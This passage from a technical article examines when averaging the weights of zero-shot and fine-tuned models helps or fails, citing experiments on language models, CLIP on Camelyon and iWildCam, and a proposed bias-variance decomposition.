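Most of the early experiments used image classifiers, but Hao and colleagues, who also developed a theory of linear regression, tested averaging on three open language models from 2024. They fine-tuned each model on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

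| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on large weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Same, averaged with the pretrained model | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Same, averaged with the pretrained model | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging helped in all six comparisons. For Llama-3-8B, the penalty added 0.16 and averaging another 0.12, raising the score from 5.68 to 5.96. These differences are small for 80 questions graded by another model, but their consistency across three models makes chance a less likely explanation.

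Hao and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance. In their linear theory, averaging outperforms a fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task only if the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights is too weak. The last two rows are consistent with this explanation if their penalty was too weak. They are also consistent with lower bias, which the theory rules out for unpenalised models but which can occur in networks whose features change. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Plain fine-tuning got worse with more passes through the data, as we would expect from overfitting, but this does not show what averaging removes.

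They also tested how much general knowledge Llama-3-8B kept, using exam questions from MMLU and everyday reasoning questions from Commonsense-QA. Fine-tuned models with high MT-Bench scores had lost more on these tests. Mixtures with a fine-tuned share above 0.5 gave a better compromise between the two. As on Task 1 in their theory, averaging may only undo part of the damage from fine-tuning here.

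Similar methods are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) merges several models trained this way, then moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting point. This last step has the same form as WiSE-FT and is also meant to recover abilities that the later training damaged. However, the starting point in *WARP* has already been trained to follow instructions, so it is not strictly a zero-shot model.

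### When averaging fails

A zero-shot model that is useless on a task adds nothing to the average and can make it worse. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on Camelyon, where the task is to decide whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour. The test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The paper's low-data figures are means over training sets of 3,000 to 30,000 images.

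| $\alpha$ | All training data | Less training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 94.3% | 87.7% |

The zero-shot model's accuracy is close to chance, so the formula puts the best mixing weight $\alpha$ near 1 and predicts that the midpoint will be worse than the fine-tuned model. The midpoint was worse, and its accuracy even fell below the mean of the two endpoints, which is 72.9% with all the data and 69.6% with less. By contrast, Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet and its five shifted versions was at or above the straight line between the endpoints for every $\alpha$.

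Krogh and Vedelsby's identity shows that averaging two models' predictions cannot give a higher squared error than the mean of their individual errors. If averaging the weights gives an accuracy below the mean of the endpoints, there are two possible explanations. Accuracy may behave differently from squared error. With two classes, a zero-shot model that is confident and often wrong can outweigh a correct fine-tuned model on many images. Alternatively, the fine-tuned weights may have moved so far from the zero-shot weights that averaging them adds a locality error. Averaging the two models' predictions on Camelyon would help to distinguish these explanations.

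Singh and colleagues nevertheless list WiSE-FT with CLIP as the only method that improved robustness on all their datasets. For Camelyon, they used source validation data to select $\alpha=1$ from 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives the fine-tuned model without averaging. The Camelyon result therefore supports fine-tuning CLIP rather than averaging.

Averaging can improve on the fine-tuned model even when the zero-shot model scores low. On iWildCam, a dataset of animals photographed by automatic cameras, Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot model scored only 15.5% at new locations, on a measure that counts all species equally. The fine-tuned model scored 39.9%, and the midpoint between the two models' weights scored 46.1%. With 182 classes, 15.5% is far better than guessing, so the zero-shot model still had information to add. On Camelyon, the zero-shot score of 51.6% is barely better than guessing,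 so the model had almost no information to add.

Averaging can also fail when both models are good. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) covered the main object in each training picture with patches from another picture. They fine-tuned the model to match the zero-shot model's features on these altered pictures while learning the ordinary pictures in the usual way. Their ViT-B/32 model scored 53.1% on the five shifted sets, compared with 48.7% for the zero-shot model, 44.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.4% for WiSE-FT at the midpoint.

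Averaging this better model with the zero-shot one hardly helped. Only values of $\alpha$ close to 1 improved accuracy under distribution shift, and they lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training may move the weights out of the low-loss region that contains the zero-shot model and most fine-tuned ones, which would be a failure of locality.

The bias product offers a simpler explanation, which they do not test. Their training method teaches the model to imitate the zero-shot model's features, so the two probably make more of the same mistakes. The new model is also more accurate than the zero-shot one on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. The formula predicts no gain from averaging the weights under these two conditions, however close the weights are. If averaging the two models' predictions also failed, shared mistakes would be the likelier cause. If it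 worked, the weights would probably be incompatible.

Xiao and colleagues did find one way to combine the methods, which was to use an ordinary WiSE-FT network as an additional teacher during their training. This slightly improved accuracy on both kinds of data. The teacher therefore still contributed useful information, which is weak evidence against the view that overlap explains everything.

### Measuring the terms separately

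None of these studies estimated the two squared biases, the variance and the bias product separately. One cannot calculate these terms from the accuracies of the zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged models. Even with exact squared errors, one could not separate the fine-tuned model's bias from its variance.

The measurements would not be difficult. They need the zero-shot model's predictions $f_0$ on labelled target data, and the predictions $f_1$ and $f_1'$ of two models fine-tuned from it on separate training samples. The errors of two independent runs have nothing in common except their bias, so

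$$B_1=\mathbb E\big[(y-f_1)(y-f_1')\big],\qquad V=\mathbb E\big[(y-f_1)^2\big]-B_1,\qquad C=\mathbb E\big[(y-f_0)(y-f_1)\big],$$

where the averages run over test examples and fine-tuning runs, with the products summed over classes. The product of two fine-tuned models' errors would average 0.20 in the first numerical example for the formula and 0.10 in the second, although the two examples have the same errors at both endpoints and at the midpoint. Averaging the predictions of $f_0$ and $f_1$, and comparing the result with the weight-averaged network, would then give the effect of locality.
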